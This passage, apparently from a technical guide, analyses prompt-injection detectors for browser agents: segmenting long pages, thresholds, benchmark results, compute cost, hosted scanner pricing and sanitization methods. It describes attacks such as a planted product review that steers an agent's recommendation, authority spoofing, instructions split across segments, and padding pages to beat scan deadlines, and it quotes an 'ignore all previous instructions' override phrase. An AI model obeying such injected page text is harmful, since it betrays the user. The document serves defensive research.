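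The last column applies to the kettle guide, because a 1% false alarm rate for a page of 21 independent segments requires a rate of about 0.048% per segment. At nearly that rate, the best detector in the table missed more than half of the attacks. That detector has 8 billion parameters. Its DeBERTa counterpart, which is the usual size for an injection classifier, had no usable threshold.

These figures are rough, because a rate of 0.05% on 24,000 prompts is at most a dozen false alarms. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same data they tested on, which inflates every detector's results, and they advise others to use separate data. Newer detectors may do much better. In Liu's comparison, Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of the attacks on one agent benchmark and all of them on the other at a 1% false-positive rate, but the comparison doesn't report recall at 0.05%.

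### Results on long documents

*LongPIBench* tests detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, about as long as the kettle guide. In each of its four tasks, a language model reads a document and gives a verdict or writes a summary. The tasks are reviewing a scientific paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an e-mail thread. For each task, the researchers had GPT-5 write 100 documents section by section. They also used real material, including e-mail threads from Enron and 100 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR rejected in 2024.

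They tested nine detectors. The table shows the lowest and highest result over the four tasks.

| Detector | How it works | Clean flagged (synthetic) | Attacks missed (synthetic) | Clean flagged (real) | Attacks missed (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Encoder | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | Encoder | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
| Protect AI's detector | Encoder (DeBERTa) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
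| fmops detector | Encoder (DistilBERT) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
| EVD | Classifier on a numerical summary of the text | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | Language model given a task with a known answer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Language model trained for the known-answer test | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention inside a language model | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
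| PIShield | Activations inside a language model | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |

No detector does well on both measures. Four of them gave nearly the same answer for every document, so their perfect scores on one measure are meaningless. Prompt Guard 2 did respond to the attacks in synthetic résumés, flagging 41% of the clean ones and all of the attacked ones. Its perfect recall on e-mail threads means little, because it also flagged 95% of the clean synthetic threads. PIShield looks the most promising, with no false alarms, but it missed 85% of the attacks in synthetic e-mail threads. With 100 documents per task, the margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points either way.

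The benchmark's main results don't show what happened to text beyond a detector's window. The researchers ran a separate test with segments because detectors might struggle with "the entire input at once", which implies that the main test used whole documents. They don't say whether the software then truncated those documents. If truncation had removed every attack, a detector would have flagged attacked documents exactly as often as clean ones. Protect AI's detector flagged 0% of both, but dilution or a failure to recognise the attacks would have produced the same result. Prompt Guard 2 must have received at least some of the attacks, because it flagged attacked and clean résumés at different rates.

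Its false alarms are harder to explain. Liu ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 512-token segments with the maximum rule, and it flagged 0.6% of clean outputs on one agent benchmark and none on the other. If 0.6% were the rate per segment, the formula would predict false alarms on about 21% of clean documents with 40 segments (roughly 20,000 tokens), well below 41–95%. The kind of text or the way the researchers ran the model probably accounts for much of the difference, so 41–95% shouldn't be taken as the normal false alarm rate for scanning long pages with Prompt Guard 2.

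The detector results also all come from one attack style, which the benchmark calls authority spoofing. The injected text is written to look like a message from someone in charge, such as a conference committee that has already decided to accept the paper. The paper-review version is about 130 words long and contains no command to ignore earlier instructions. A classifier trained mainly on "ignore previous" attacks might miss it in a document of any length.

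In the segment test, the researchers cut each document into equal segments and flagged the document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced missed attacks for most detectors but produced many more false alarms, while larger segments did the opposite. They found no segment size that gave any detector a good balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

This is expected, since shorter segments reduce dilution but give each document more chances of a false alarm. The test gives only one pair of error rates for each segment size, so it can't show whether a higher threshold for the shorter segments would have balanced the two errors better. A developer should choose segment length and threshold together.

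### Other ways to combine scores

**Averaging the highest few scores.** A scanner can score a page by the mean of its two or three highest segment scores, so that one stray high score doesn't decide the outcome. If one segment scores 0.99 and the rest 0.01, the mean of the top three is 0.34, below a threshold of 0.5. This would prevent the false alarm in which a cut turned "Do not ignore the instructions above about limescale" into an order, because only one segment contained the broken sentence.

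It would also miss any injection that lies in a single segment. With 510-token segments and an overlap of 128, a 40-token instruction falls entirely within two segments at 23% of starting positions. An overlap of 255 raises this to 85%, which makes averaging the top two scores reasonable, but adds ten segments to the kettle guide. The larger overlap doesn't help with a harmless passage that resembles an attack, because that passage will usually appear in two segments too.

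A related rule flags a page only if at least two segments score above the threshold. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per segment and 21 independent segments, the false alarm rate per page would fall from 2.1% to 0.02%. Neighbouring segments share text and often cause false alarms together, so the real reduction would be smaller.

A single threshold flags long clean pages more often than short ones, even when the overall false-alarm rate is on target. Suppose half of an agent's clean pages fill one segment and half fill 21. If segment scores were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of all clean pages would flag about 0.09% of the short ones and 1.9% of the long ones. The developer can instead group pages by number of segments and set each group's threshold using clean pages from that group.

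*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) tested this approach on detectors of AI-generated text. Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false-positive rate at the intended 5%. When a single threshold was set on 200-token texts, the false-positive rate on 10-token texts was 29% with one detector and 1% with another. The test varied the length of texts scored in one piece, so it doesn't measure the effect of having more segments. But the errors went in opposite directions for the two detectors, which is a good reason to measure each group instead of relying on the formula.

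The drawback is lower recall on long pages, because their threshold has to be higher. An attacker can exploit this by posting on long pages or padding a page with harmless text. Each group also needs enough clean pages of its own to set its threshold.

**A learned combiner.** A small second model can learn how to turn segment scores into a page score. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + b_3 \ln n,$$

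where $p$ is the estimated probability that the page is attacked, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are its two highest segment scores, $n$ is the number of segments, and training sets the four weights $b$. A negative $b_3$ has much the same effect as a higher threshold for longer pages, and a positive $b_2$ gives credit for a second high score. Training needs only a label for each page, which suits public datasets that don't mark where the injection is.

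But the combiner learns from the attacks in its training set. If those attacks usually repeat an instruction several times, it will learn to associate attacks with several high scores and may pass a page with only one. Training it also requires realistic attacked pages, while the maximum rule needs only clean pages to set its threshold.

The maximum rule with a threshold set on whole pages is therefore the sensible default. Separate thresholds for different page lengths are worth adding when the agent's pages vary a lot in size and the developer has enough clean pages to set them.

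### Attacks spread over several segments

All these methods miss any meaning that appears only when segments are read together. The classifier scores each segment separately, and the combining rule receives only the scores, so two pages with the same list of scores always get the same result.

Suppose one review on the kettle guide ends with "our editors' final choice is the model in the blue box", and a caption 3,000 tokens later describes the planted kettle as coming in a blue box. A third passage includes a request for anyone summarising the guide to give only the editors' final choice. Each passage could pass for ordinary shopping text, so all 21 segments may score low. But the agent's model reads the three together and may recommend the planted kettle.

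Lowering the threshold enough to flag this page would also flag many clean shopping pages. A second model that reviews only flagged segments would miss the attack too, because the classifier wouldn't have flagged any of this page's segments. A model can detect this attack only by reading the passages together.

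## Computing cost and waiting time

A scanner can score the kettle guide's 21 segments one after another on one processor, or all at once on 21 processors. Both methods use the same amount of computation, but the parallel scan takes about 1/21 of the time. Computing cost and waiting time need separate estimates because the developer pays for the total computation, while the user notices only the wait.

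### Estimating the work

A common rule of thumb for estimating computing cost is two operations per parameter per token, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. The token table doesn't count toward this estimate, since the model only looks up one row for each token. That leaves 86 million parameters in the larger Prompt Guard 2, or 172 million operations per token.

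At 512 tokens per segment, scanning the guide's extracted text takes 21 × 512 × 172 million operations, or about 1.85 trillion. Scanning its source takes 157 × 512 × 172 million, or about 13.8 trillion.

This rule leaves out self-attention, whose computation grows with the square of the input length. The 21 segments contain about 5.5 million token pairs (21 × 512²), while a single pass over 8,000 tokens would process 64 million. In a model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, each pair takes about 37,000 operations. DeBERTa's position terms add some further operations, which the table below ignores.

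| Trillions of operations | Parameters | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text, 21 segments | 1.85 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| Extracted text, one pass | 1.38 | 2.36 | 3.74 |
| Page source, 157 segments | 13.8 | 1.5 | 15.3 |
| Page source, one pass | 10.3 | 133 | 143 |

At 512 tokens, attention adds only about 11% to the work, so the simple rule is good enough for planning. Attention equals the rest of the work at about 4,700 tokens and exceeds it beyond that. A larger model reaches this point later because it has more parameters relative to the attention work for each pair of tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers reaches it at about 30,000 tokens.

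Splitting a page therefore saves computation on long inputs, even though the classifier processes overlapping tokens twice. The real saving may be larger than the table shows. By this count, 8,000 tokens should take about 18 times as long as 1,000, but the long-input encoder described earlier took 37 times as long. Moving large attention tables through memory probably accounts for some of the difference.

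### From work to waiting time

Graphics cards process several segments together in a batch. If there are $n$ segments, $b$ fit in a batch and each batch takes time $t_b$, the wait is roughly

$$T = T_{\text{extract}} + T_{\text{tokenize}} + T_{\text{queue}} + \left\lceil \frac{n}{b} \right\rceil t_b.$$

The queue is the time a request spends waiting for a free processor. It can be the largest term on a busy server.

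According to Meta's model card, as re-uploaded by hipocap, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model took 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, and the smaller one took 19.3 milliseconds. The table applies these times to the kettle guide. Its last column assumes the best case, in which a batch of 16 segments takes no longer than a single segment.

| Model | View | One segment at a time | Batches of 16, best case |
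|---|---|---|---|
| 86M | Extracted text | 1.94 s | 0.18 s |
| 86M | Page source | 14.5 s | 0.92 s |
| 22M | Extracted text | 0.41 s | 0.04 s |
| 22M | Page source | 3.0 s | 0.19 s |

In the worst case, a batch of 16 takes 16 times as long as one segment, and batching saves no time. The actual time depends on how much of the card's capacity one segment uses. At 92.4 milliseconds per segment, the A100 performs just under a trillion operations a second, while NVIDIA rates it at up to 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. That leaves a lot of capacity for larger batches, so the real wait is probably closer to the last column. But the model card doesn't give the batch size or numerical precision behind its latencies, so a developer should measure $t_b$ on the actual hardware. F5 gives the same advice for its own scanner.

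A server can also batch segments from different users' pages by holding a segment for a few milliseconds until others arrive. Each page waits slightly longer, but the card processes more pages per hour.

### Padding and memory

All the segments in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The kettle guide needs only 150 of these, all in its last segment. A batch with more varied lengths can need far more. If it contains one full segment of 512 tokens and 15 comments of 64 tokens each, the classifier processes 8,192 tokens, of which 6,720 are padding. Sorting segments by length before batching avoids most of this padding.

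The software also has to pass the classifier a mask that marks the padding, so that attention ignores it. Without the mask, padding can change the score, so the same segment may score differently depending on what else is in its batch. A developer can check for this by scoring a short segment alone and then in a batch with a long one.

Memory limits the batch size. The larger Prompt Guard 2 has 12 attention heads in each layer, so one layer's attention weights for a 512-token segment take about 6 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The same weights take about 100 megabytes for a batch of 16 segments and about 1 gigabyte for all 157 source segments. Processing all 60,000 tokens of source as one segment would need 86 gigabytes, more than the largest A100 has. F5 lists a base memory requirement of 655 megabytes for its Prompt Guard processor and warns that memory use rises with the number of segments.

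### The slowest request

If the scanner sends each segment as a separate request, the scan isn't finished until the last response arrives. Suppose 1% of requests take longer than a second, perhaps because a server is busy. If delays are independent, the calculation is the same as for false alarms, and at least one of the guide's 21 requests will be that slow on 19% of scans. With 157 requests for the source, this rises to 79%. The average time per request is therefore a poor estimate of how long users wait.

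Developers should measure how long whole pages take to scan and look at the slowest 1% as well as the average. Sending several segments in one request leaves fewer chances for a delay. Developers can also send a late segment to a second server and use whichever answer comes first, though this duplicates a little work.

### What hosted scanners charge

Developers can pay a company to run a classifier for them. The table shows the price of scanning 1,000 copies of the kettle guide, assuming four characters per token and no free allowances. Only the Groq figures include the 128-token overlap.

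| Service | Price | Documented limit | Extracted text | Page source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | $0.03 per million tokens | 512 tokens per request | $0.32 | $2.41 |
| Groq, Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | $0.04 per million tokens | 512 tokens per request | $0.42 | $3.21 |
| Google Model Armor | $0.10 per million tokens | 10,000 or 65,536 tokens | $0.80 | $6.00 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | 200 text units per second | $4.80 | $36.00 |
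| Azure Prompt Shields | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | 10,000 characters per request | $12.16 | $91.20 |

Groq's prices come from its pages *Prompt Guard 2 86M* and *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, which list both models as previews. The developer still has to split the web page into segments. Groq's sample code sends text instead of token IDs, so the service tokenizes each segment again. Making segments a few tokens shorter than 510 leaves room in case the second count is higher.

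Google Cloud's Model Armor offers 2 million free tokens a month, enough to scan the guide's extracted text 250 times or its source 33 times. One version of Google Cloud's quota page gives an input limit of 65,536 tokens for prompt injection, and another gives 10,000. The higher limit is probably newer, because that version of the page also covers images, which Model Armor now screens. The extracted text fits within either limit, but the source fits only within the higher one.

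When the limit was 2,000 tokens, Google Cloud warned that longer inputs would reduce accuracy without causing an error. Developers can test the current behavior by putting a known injection at the end of a long page.

**Amazon.** A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so the guide's extracted text is 32 units and its source is 240. The table uses the content-filter price from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, on the assumption that it also applies to checks for prompt attacks. AWS set the content-filter quota at 200 text units a second in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025), so checking the guide's source once would use more than one second's quota.

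In June 2026, AWS added an interface that returns scores instead of a decision to block. Jinno (2026) tried it in *InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!* An order to ignore all previous instructions and reveal the system prompt scored 1.0 for jailbreak but 0.0 for prompt injection, so a scanner for web pages shouldn't rely on the injection score alone. Every score Jinno reported was a multiple of 0.2. If the scale is always that coarse, a developer can't set the very strict thresholds that long pages require.

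Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a maximum prompt length of 10,000 characters for Prompt Shields. TrueFoundry, which makes software for managing language-model traffic, says longer requests fail unless the developer splits them. The guide's extracted text therefore needs at least four requests, and its source needs at least 24.

Microsoft bills by text record, which is also up to 1,000 characters, and 5,000 records are free each month. The price in the table comes from Turbo360, which sells tools for managing Azure costs. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* uses the same price in its sample settings. Microsoft's actual price can depend on the customer's agreement.

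Having the agent read 1,000 copies of the guide's extracted text costs $17.60 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on Bedrock, at $2.20 per million input tokens. Scanning them with the larger Prompt Guard 2 on Groq would add about 2% to that cost, and Prompt Shields would add about 69%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the copies costs $1.76, and scanning them with either Amazon's or Microsoft's scanner would cost more than that.

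### Where to put the scan

The system can scan each page before the agent reads it, holding the page until the scan finishes. This is the safest arrangement and the easiest to implement correctly, because the agent's model never receives a flagged page. But the user must wait for the full scan of every page.

The scan can run while the agent's model starts reading the page. The system holds any action until the result arrives, so the scan adds waiting time only if it takes longer than the model's own work. If the model takes three seconds to plan its next step, the 1.94-second scan of the extracted text adds no waiting time, while a 14.5-second scan of the source adds 11.5 seconds.

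This arrangement is safe only if the system holds back every action that could do harm. That includes opening another web page, because an injected instruction can make the agent put private data in the address. It also includes showing an answer to the user, since the kettle attack succeeds as soon as the recommendation appears. If the scan flags the page, the system must also discard whatever the model wrote after reading it, or the injected instruction may survive in the agent's notes.

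The scanner can start while the page is loading, scoring the first segment once 510 tokens have arrived and another after every 382 more. If the classifier keeps pace with the download, only the last segment is left to score when the page is complete. This works best for page source rather than extracted text, because many extractors need the entire page to decide what is boilerplate. Scripts can change text that the scanner has already scored, so the system should compare the final text with the scanned text and rescan any segment that differs.

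### The BrowseSafe pipeline

*BrowseSafe*, by Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) at Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a complete pipeline for a browser agent. It is the predecessor of BrowseSafe++, and its benchmark supplied the HTML pages on which goodwiinz's detector did poorly. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Developers mark every tool that can return untrusted content, such as web pages, e-mails or calendar entries. Each use of a marked tool starts a scan.
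2. The system removes summaries and other text that a model has added, so that the classifier receives only the raw content. A summary could leave out the injection, or the injection could already have influenced it.
3. If the content exceeds a fixed number of tokens, the system cuts it into segments without overlap and sends each one to the classifier as a separate, parallel request.
4. If the classifier flags any segment, the system treats the whole page as malicious.
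5. The system replaces the flagged tool call with a placeholder that explains what happened, so the agent can change course and tell the user. The placeholder omits the malicious text, because the agent might otherwise obey it while trying to describe it.

Zhang and colleagues say the scan runs in parallel with the model's planning, which hides most of the delay. Elsewhere they describe scanning the content before handing it to the agent. They don't explain how to reconcile the two descriptions, or which actions the system holds while a scan is unfinished. Anyone copying the design has to resolve this, because only the parallel version needs a reliable way to hold actions until the scan finishes.

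Cutting a page into segments without overlap can split an injection between two segments. With 510-token segments, a 39-token overlap would keep a 40-token injection whole and add only about 8% to the work. The published accuracy doesn't measure the effect of splitting, because the researchers gave each model the full HTML of every test page, up to 80,000 tokens. In those tests, their detector caught 84.1% of the attacks, and 97.8% of its flags were correct. Recall could be higher or lower with segments.

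The detector is based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, it does about 35 times as much computation per token as the larger Prompt Guard 2. Its median time was still under one second, compared with around two seconds for GPT-5 and between 23 and 36 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are 2025 models, but the comparison shows why a large model that reasons before answering is awkward to use for scanning every page. The published times are only medians, so we don't know how long the slowest requests took, which matters most when a page is split into many parallel requests.

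They also report 0.19 seconds for each of the two Prompt Guard 2 models on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card. This can't be the time for a full scan of a page as long as the kettle guide's source, because the larger model would have to perform about 73 trillion operations a second, which is implausible on such hardware. The equal times are also odd, since the smaller model needs about a quarter of the computation. The figure may cover a single window, in which case truncation could partly explain why the two models caught only 21% and 22% of the attacks.

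### Reusing earlier scores

An agent often opens the same page more than once, and most of the text is usually unchanged. The scanner can store each segment's score under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact tokens. When the same segment appears again, the scanner looks up the score instead of running the classifier.

Reusing scores for unchanged segments saves less when the text is cut at fixed intervals. Suppose someone adds a 60-token review at token 3,000 of the guide's extracted text. The first seven segments stay the same, but every later cut falls 60 tokens earlier in the old text. The classifier has to score the other 14 segments again, although nearly all their text is old. Restarting the cuts at each heading limits the rescoring to the section that changed, but creates a few more short segments.

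The fingerprint must come from the text the agent is about to receive. A cache based on the web address would approve a page that has changed since the last visit, or one that the site shows only to AI agents. The stored entry should also record the classifier's version, because a new model has to score everything again. Storing the score instead of the decision lets the developer change the threshold without another scan.

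### Stopping at the first flag

Under the maximum rule, the scanner can stop as soon as one segment's score crosses the threshold. If only one of the guide's 21 segments would be flagged and the scanner scores them one at a time in random order, it scores 11 segments on average and skips the other 10.

Stopping the scan at the first flagged segment saves very little work overall, because a page that passes still needs every segment scored. If the scanner flags about 2% of pages, stopping early saves about 1% of the total work. It saves nothing if all 21 segments are already in one batch. It also leaves the remaining segments unscored, and those scores help a person find the injection and are needed by the developer to set thresholds. The first flag is more useful for responding quickly, because the system can block the page immediately while the scan continues in the background.

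### When the scan runs out of time

Every scan needs an overall deadline, because a time limit on each request doesn't cap the total. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that splits long text into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and sends them to Prompt Shields one after another. Its example allows three seconds per request but doesn't limit the number of pieces or the total time. The kettle guide's source needs 24 requests, so scanning it could take 72 seconds without any request timing out.

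If the scan fails, the system can either let the page through or block it. API7's gateway blocks by default. Google's Vertex platform can continue without screening if Model Armor is unavailable, according to Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*. That may be sensible for a chatbot whose users would otherwise get no answer, but with web pages, attackers could exploit it by making a page long enough that the scan fails.

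With a ten-second deadline, a scanner that runs the larger Prompt Guard 2 on one segment at a time can score 108 segments, or about 41,000 tokens. If it lets through pages it hasn't finished scanning, an attacker can evade it by placing the injection after that point. Blocking those pages prevents this, but it also blocks long harmless pages such as the guide's source.

The safer default is to retry the missing segments once, then block the page if any are still missing. If any completed segment has already crossed the threshold, the scanner can flag the page without waiting for the others. Otherwise it should report the page as unscanned, never as clean. If the page is important to the task, the system could give the agent only the passages that the classifier has scored and passed.

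## Longer windows and two-stage scanning

A scanner that scores each 510-token segment separately can't detect an attack whose parts lie in different segments. Each of the kettle guide's 21 segments is also another chance of a false alarm. A developer can use a classifier that reads more text at once, or pass suspicious segments to a larger model that reads them in context. Other methods remove the injected text, or withhold the parts of the page that the task doesn't need.

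### Classifiers with longer windows

With a 2,048-token window and a 256-token overlap, the guide's extracted text needs 5 segments instead of 21, and its page source needs 34 instead of 157. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of clean segments and its errors are independent, the false-positive rate for the whole page source falls from 14.5% to 3.3%. But each segment now has four times as much text that could trigger a false positive, so the false-positive rate per segment may well be higher.

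Longer segments also keep more attacks together. An instruction spread over 640 tokens never fits in a 510-token segment, but it fits entirely within one of the longer segments at about 79% of starting positions. The blue box attack still doesn't fit, because two of its parts are 3,000 tokens apart.

The drawback of a longer window is that it dilutes short instructions. In the rough attention calculation used earlier, a 40-token instruction gets 7.8% of the weight in a 510-token input but only 2% in a 2,046-token one. To get half the weight, its tokens' raw scores must exceed those of the other tokens by 3.9 instead of 2.5. A detector has to learn to produce this larger gap by training on long examples.

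According to Liu, the five detectors with windows above 512 tokens use ModernBERT or Qwen3, a family of language models, as their base. ModernBERT reduces the computation for long inputs by restricting attention in most of its layers. In eight of the base version's 22 layers, each token attends to the whole input, and in the other 14 it attends only to the 128 tokens around it. A 2,048-token input therefore needs about 37 million token pairs, compared with 92 million if every layer used full attention. The reduction can't exceed 64%, because the number of pairs in the eight full layers still grows with the square of the input length. ModernBERT also removes padding before the computation, so batches of segments with different lengths waste little work.

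### Accepted length and training length

A model's advertised window is the length its software accepts, which may be much longer than most of the text it was trained on. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, but its developers trained it on 1.7 trillion tokens in pieces of up to 1,024 tokens before adding 300 billion tokens of longer text. If someone then trains it to detect injections using only short prompts, it still hasn't been trained to find one in 2,000 tokens of reviews.

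Liu's comparison doesn't vary the length of the input, so it can't show whether recall falls as a 2,048-token window fills. Detectors with the same window size perform very differently, as in the test on contracts. The table gives Liu's figures for recall at a 1% false-positive rate on three benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench (simulated customer service, with attacks in product names) and BIPIA (attacks inside e-mails, tables and answers about code).

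| Detector | Window (tokens) | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 2,048 | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 2,048 | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 2,048 | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2,048 | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 1,024 | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 512 | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |

Qualifire Sentinel does worse than the 512-token Prompt Guard 2 on both agent benchmarks, and Sentinel v2 does worse on AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs scores highest on both, and its training set includes five public datasets of injections planted in documents and tool responses. Training on that kind of text probably matters more than window size.

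A developer can measure the effect of length by placing the same injections in 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens of clean page text. If recall drops sharply after 1,000 tokens, the scanner should split pages into segments of at most 1,000 tokens, even though the model accepts more.

### Reading a language model's activations

A language model that follows instructions probably has some internal signal for whether a text contains one. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, read that signal directly instead of asking the model for an opinion:

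1. They give the text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as if a user had sent it. The model generates no answer.
2. They take the vector of the final token at layer 14 of 32. By then this vector has drawn on every earlier token.
3. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector $h$ by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a score:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

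Training sets only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the language model unchanged. Zou and colleagues used 20,000 texts, half of them with an injected instruction, and chose the layer that worked best on texts held back from training. The Wikipedia texts among them ran from 100 to 10,000 words, with instructions at random positions, so PIShield was trained on long inputs. When they tried the same method on a version of Llama not trained to follow instructions, no layer gave good results, which supports their explanation of where the signal comes from.

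Averaged across all the test sets, PIShield wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. On four sets of short texts, both error rates were at most 1%. On two sets of long texts (up to 10,000 words), it flagged 2% and 0% of clean texts and missed 0% and 2% of attacks. ProtectAI v2, which scanned the same texts in segments, flagged 13% and 22% of clean texts and missed 89% and 69% of attacks.

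The long sets have only 100 texts each, and every attacked text contained three copies of an explicit instruction to give a certain answer to a certain question, which is easier to detect than one polite sentence in a review. PIShield missed up to 85% of the authority-spoofing attacks in *LongPIBench*. Zou and colleagues also warn of false alarms on data that legitimately contains instructions. A kettle guide, for example, may tell readers how to descale the kettle.

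PIShield reports 0.033 seconds per text, compared with about 0.012 for DeBERTa classifiers. In that time, an A100 at its rated maximum could run an 8-billion-parameter model over only about 640 tokens, so the figure probably reflects short texts. Running the model over the guide's 8,000 tokens takes about 160 trillion operations, 79 times as many as scanning the guide's 21 segments with the larger Prompt Guard 2. This would take at least half a second on the same card. Stopping after layer 14 would avoid more than half of these operations. A developer whose agent runs on an open model can also use that model for detection, but the page still needs a separate pass because PIShield gives the model the page without the user's request.

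### Checking suspicious parts against the page

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, select parts of a page by what they are, such as a form or a comment, before any model judges whether they look malicious. A language model then checks each part against the page around it:

1. **Extraction.** Fixed code patterns find forms, comments, e-mails, messages, duplicated elements and scripts that alter pixels. Pop-ups vary too much for patterns, so GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, looks for them.
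2. **Pruning.** The software removes scripts, styles and repeated menus, then removes content that has no bearing on the part under review. For a comment, it keeps the main post and the replies in the same chain.
3. **Checks.** GPT-4o receives the part with the pruned page and works through a series of questions. Does the page already have an element for this purpose? Does the text pressure or mislead the reader? Does it collect sensitive data without good reason? Each type of element has further questions of its own.
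4. **Decision.** If any part fails, the system flags the page and reports which part it was.

Wang and colleagues tested WebSentinel on 3,698 attacked pages, covering five kinds of attack, and 1,252 clean pages. It classified 99.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best competing detector. WebSentinel missed at most 1.2% of any kind of attack and wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of any group of clean pages.

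They also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the results on EIA, an attack that adds deceptive forms and elements to a page, and on 76 clean pages from Mind2Web, a collection of real websites.

| Version | Attacks missed (EIA) | Clean pages flagged (Mind2Web) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Plain yes-or-no question instead of the checks | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Each part judged without the page | 49.7% | 54.8% |
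| Whole page judged without extraction | 62.3% | 39.5% |

The same model missed nearly a third of the attacks when asked a yes-or-no question, but almost none when given specific checks. Context mattered even more, partly because recognizing a duplicate element requires seeing the original. Pruning hardly changed accuracy, but unpruned pages had 11 times as many tokens and took 6.3 times as long to process.

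These results depend on the extraction step. It found 1% of the pop-ups in a set of clean pages with code patterns alone, 64.8% with GPT-4o and a simple prompt, and all of them with a carefully written prompt. Wang and colleagues wrote their patterns for the kinds of elements the five attacks use, including the comment markup of Reddit and GitLab. A shop that marks up its reviews differently would need its own pattern for the planted kettle review to reach the checks.

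In a test where an attacker rewrote the injection up to 20 times to evade the defence, the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%.

### Locating or removing the injected passage

If the system blocks the kettle guide because of one review, the user loses the rest of the guide. If the system could find exactly where the injected passage starts and ends, it could delete that passage and give the agent the other reviews.

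*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first splits each sentence into pieces wherever two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning, as measured by the vectors a language model assigns to them. It then uses binary search to find the shortest beginning of the text that a detector flags, which takes about ten detector calls for 1,000 pieces. The last piece of that beginning should contain the injected instruction, so the method sets it aside and repeats the search on what remains.

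The detector responds mainly to instructions, so it can miss the data that comes with one, such as a fake product description. The third step therefore tests whether a suspect passage fits its surroundings. If $B$ is the user's request with the clean text before the passage, $D$ is the passage and $R$ is the text after it, a small language model computes

$$\mathrm{CIS} = \ln P(R \mid B) - \ln P(R \mid B, D).$$

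A positive value means the passage makes the text after it less likely, which is a sign that the passage doesn't belong there.

Binary search works only if a flagged beginning stays flagged as the text gets longer. Dilution can break this rule, and so can a detector that flags any long text. *PISanitizer* tested PromptLocate on texts of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. PromptLocate's underlying detector flagged every clean text, and PromptLocate then deleted harmless passages. On a task that requires matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs, PromptLocate lowered accuracy without any attack from 100% to 27%. Attacks succeeded at most 7% of the time, but processing a text and answering took 634 to 761 seconds on average, compared with about ten seconds without a defence. *LongPIBench*, as noted earlier, found much higher attack success on full papers.

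PISanitizer skips detection. It gives the text to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the order "Do anything you are told to do in the following context" and has the model generate a single token. If the text contains an injected instruction, the model should attend to it strongly when it chooses that token. The score for token $k$ is

$$s_k = \max_{l}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{lh},$$

where $a_k^{lh}$ is the attention that the generated token pays to token $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads. Taking the highest layer average keeps uninformative layers from hiding a strong signal. The software smooths the scores, merges peaks that are less than ten tokens apart and deletes the group with the highest peak if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, in case there are several injections.

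With PISanitizer, attacks on six long-text datasets succeeded at most 4% of the time, compared with 27% to 100% without it. It deleted 90% of the injected tokens on average, and 80% of what it deleted was injected. At these rates, it would delete about 36 tokens of a 40-token instruction in the kettle guide, along with about 9 harmless ones. On clean texts, it deleted fewer than one token on average. Sanitizing a text took about 1.8 seconds on an H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100.

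Six attempts to evade PISanitizer also succeeded at most 4% of the time. Attackers face a dilemma, because an instruction that the model readily obeys also attracts its attention. But the test texts were papers, reports, news, encyclopedia passages and code, which seldom contain instructions for the reader. Recipes, manuals and shopping pages often do, and PISanitizer might delete those instructions. The agent would then receive a page with a few words missing and no sign that they had been removed, so the system should log each deletion.

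### Withholding what the task doesn't need

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) uses a page's structure to limit what a browser agent reads and which buttons it can press. It relies on the path from the top of the HTML tree to an element. The path to a "buy" button usually consists of containers that the site's developers wrote, with no text from strangers.

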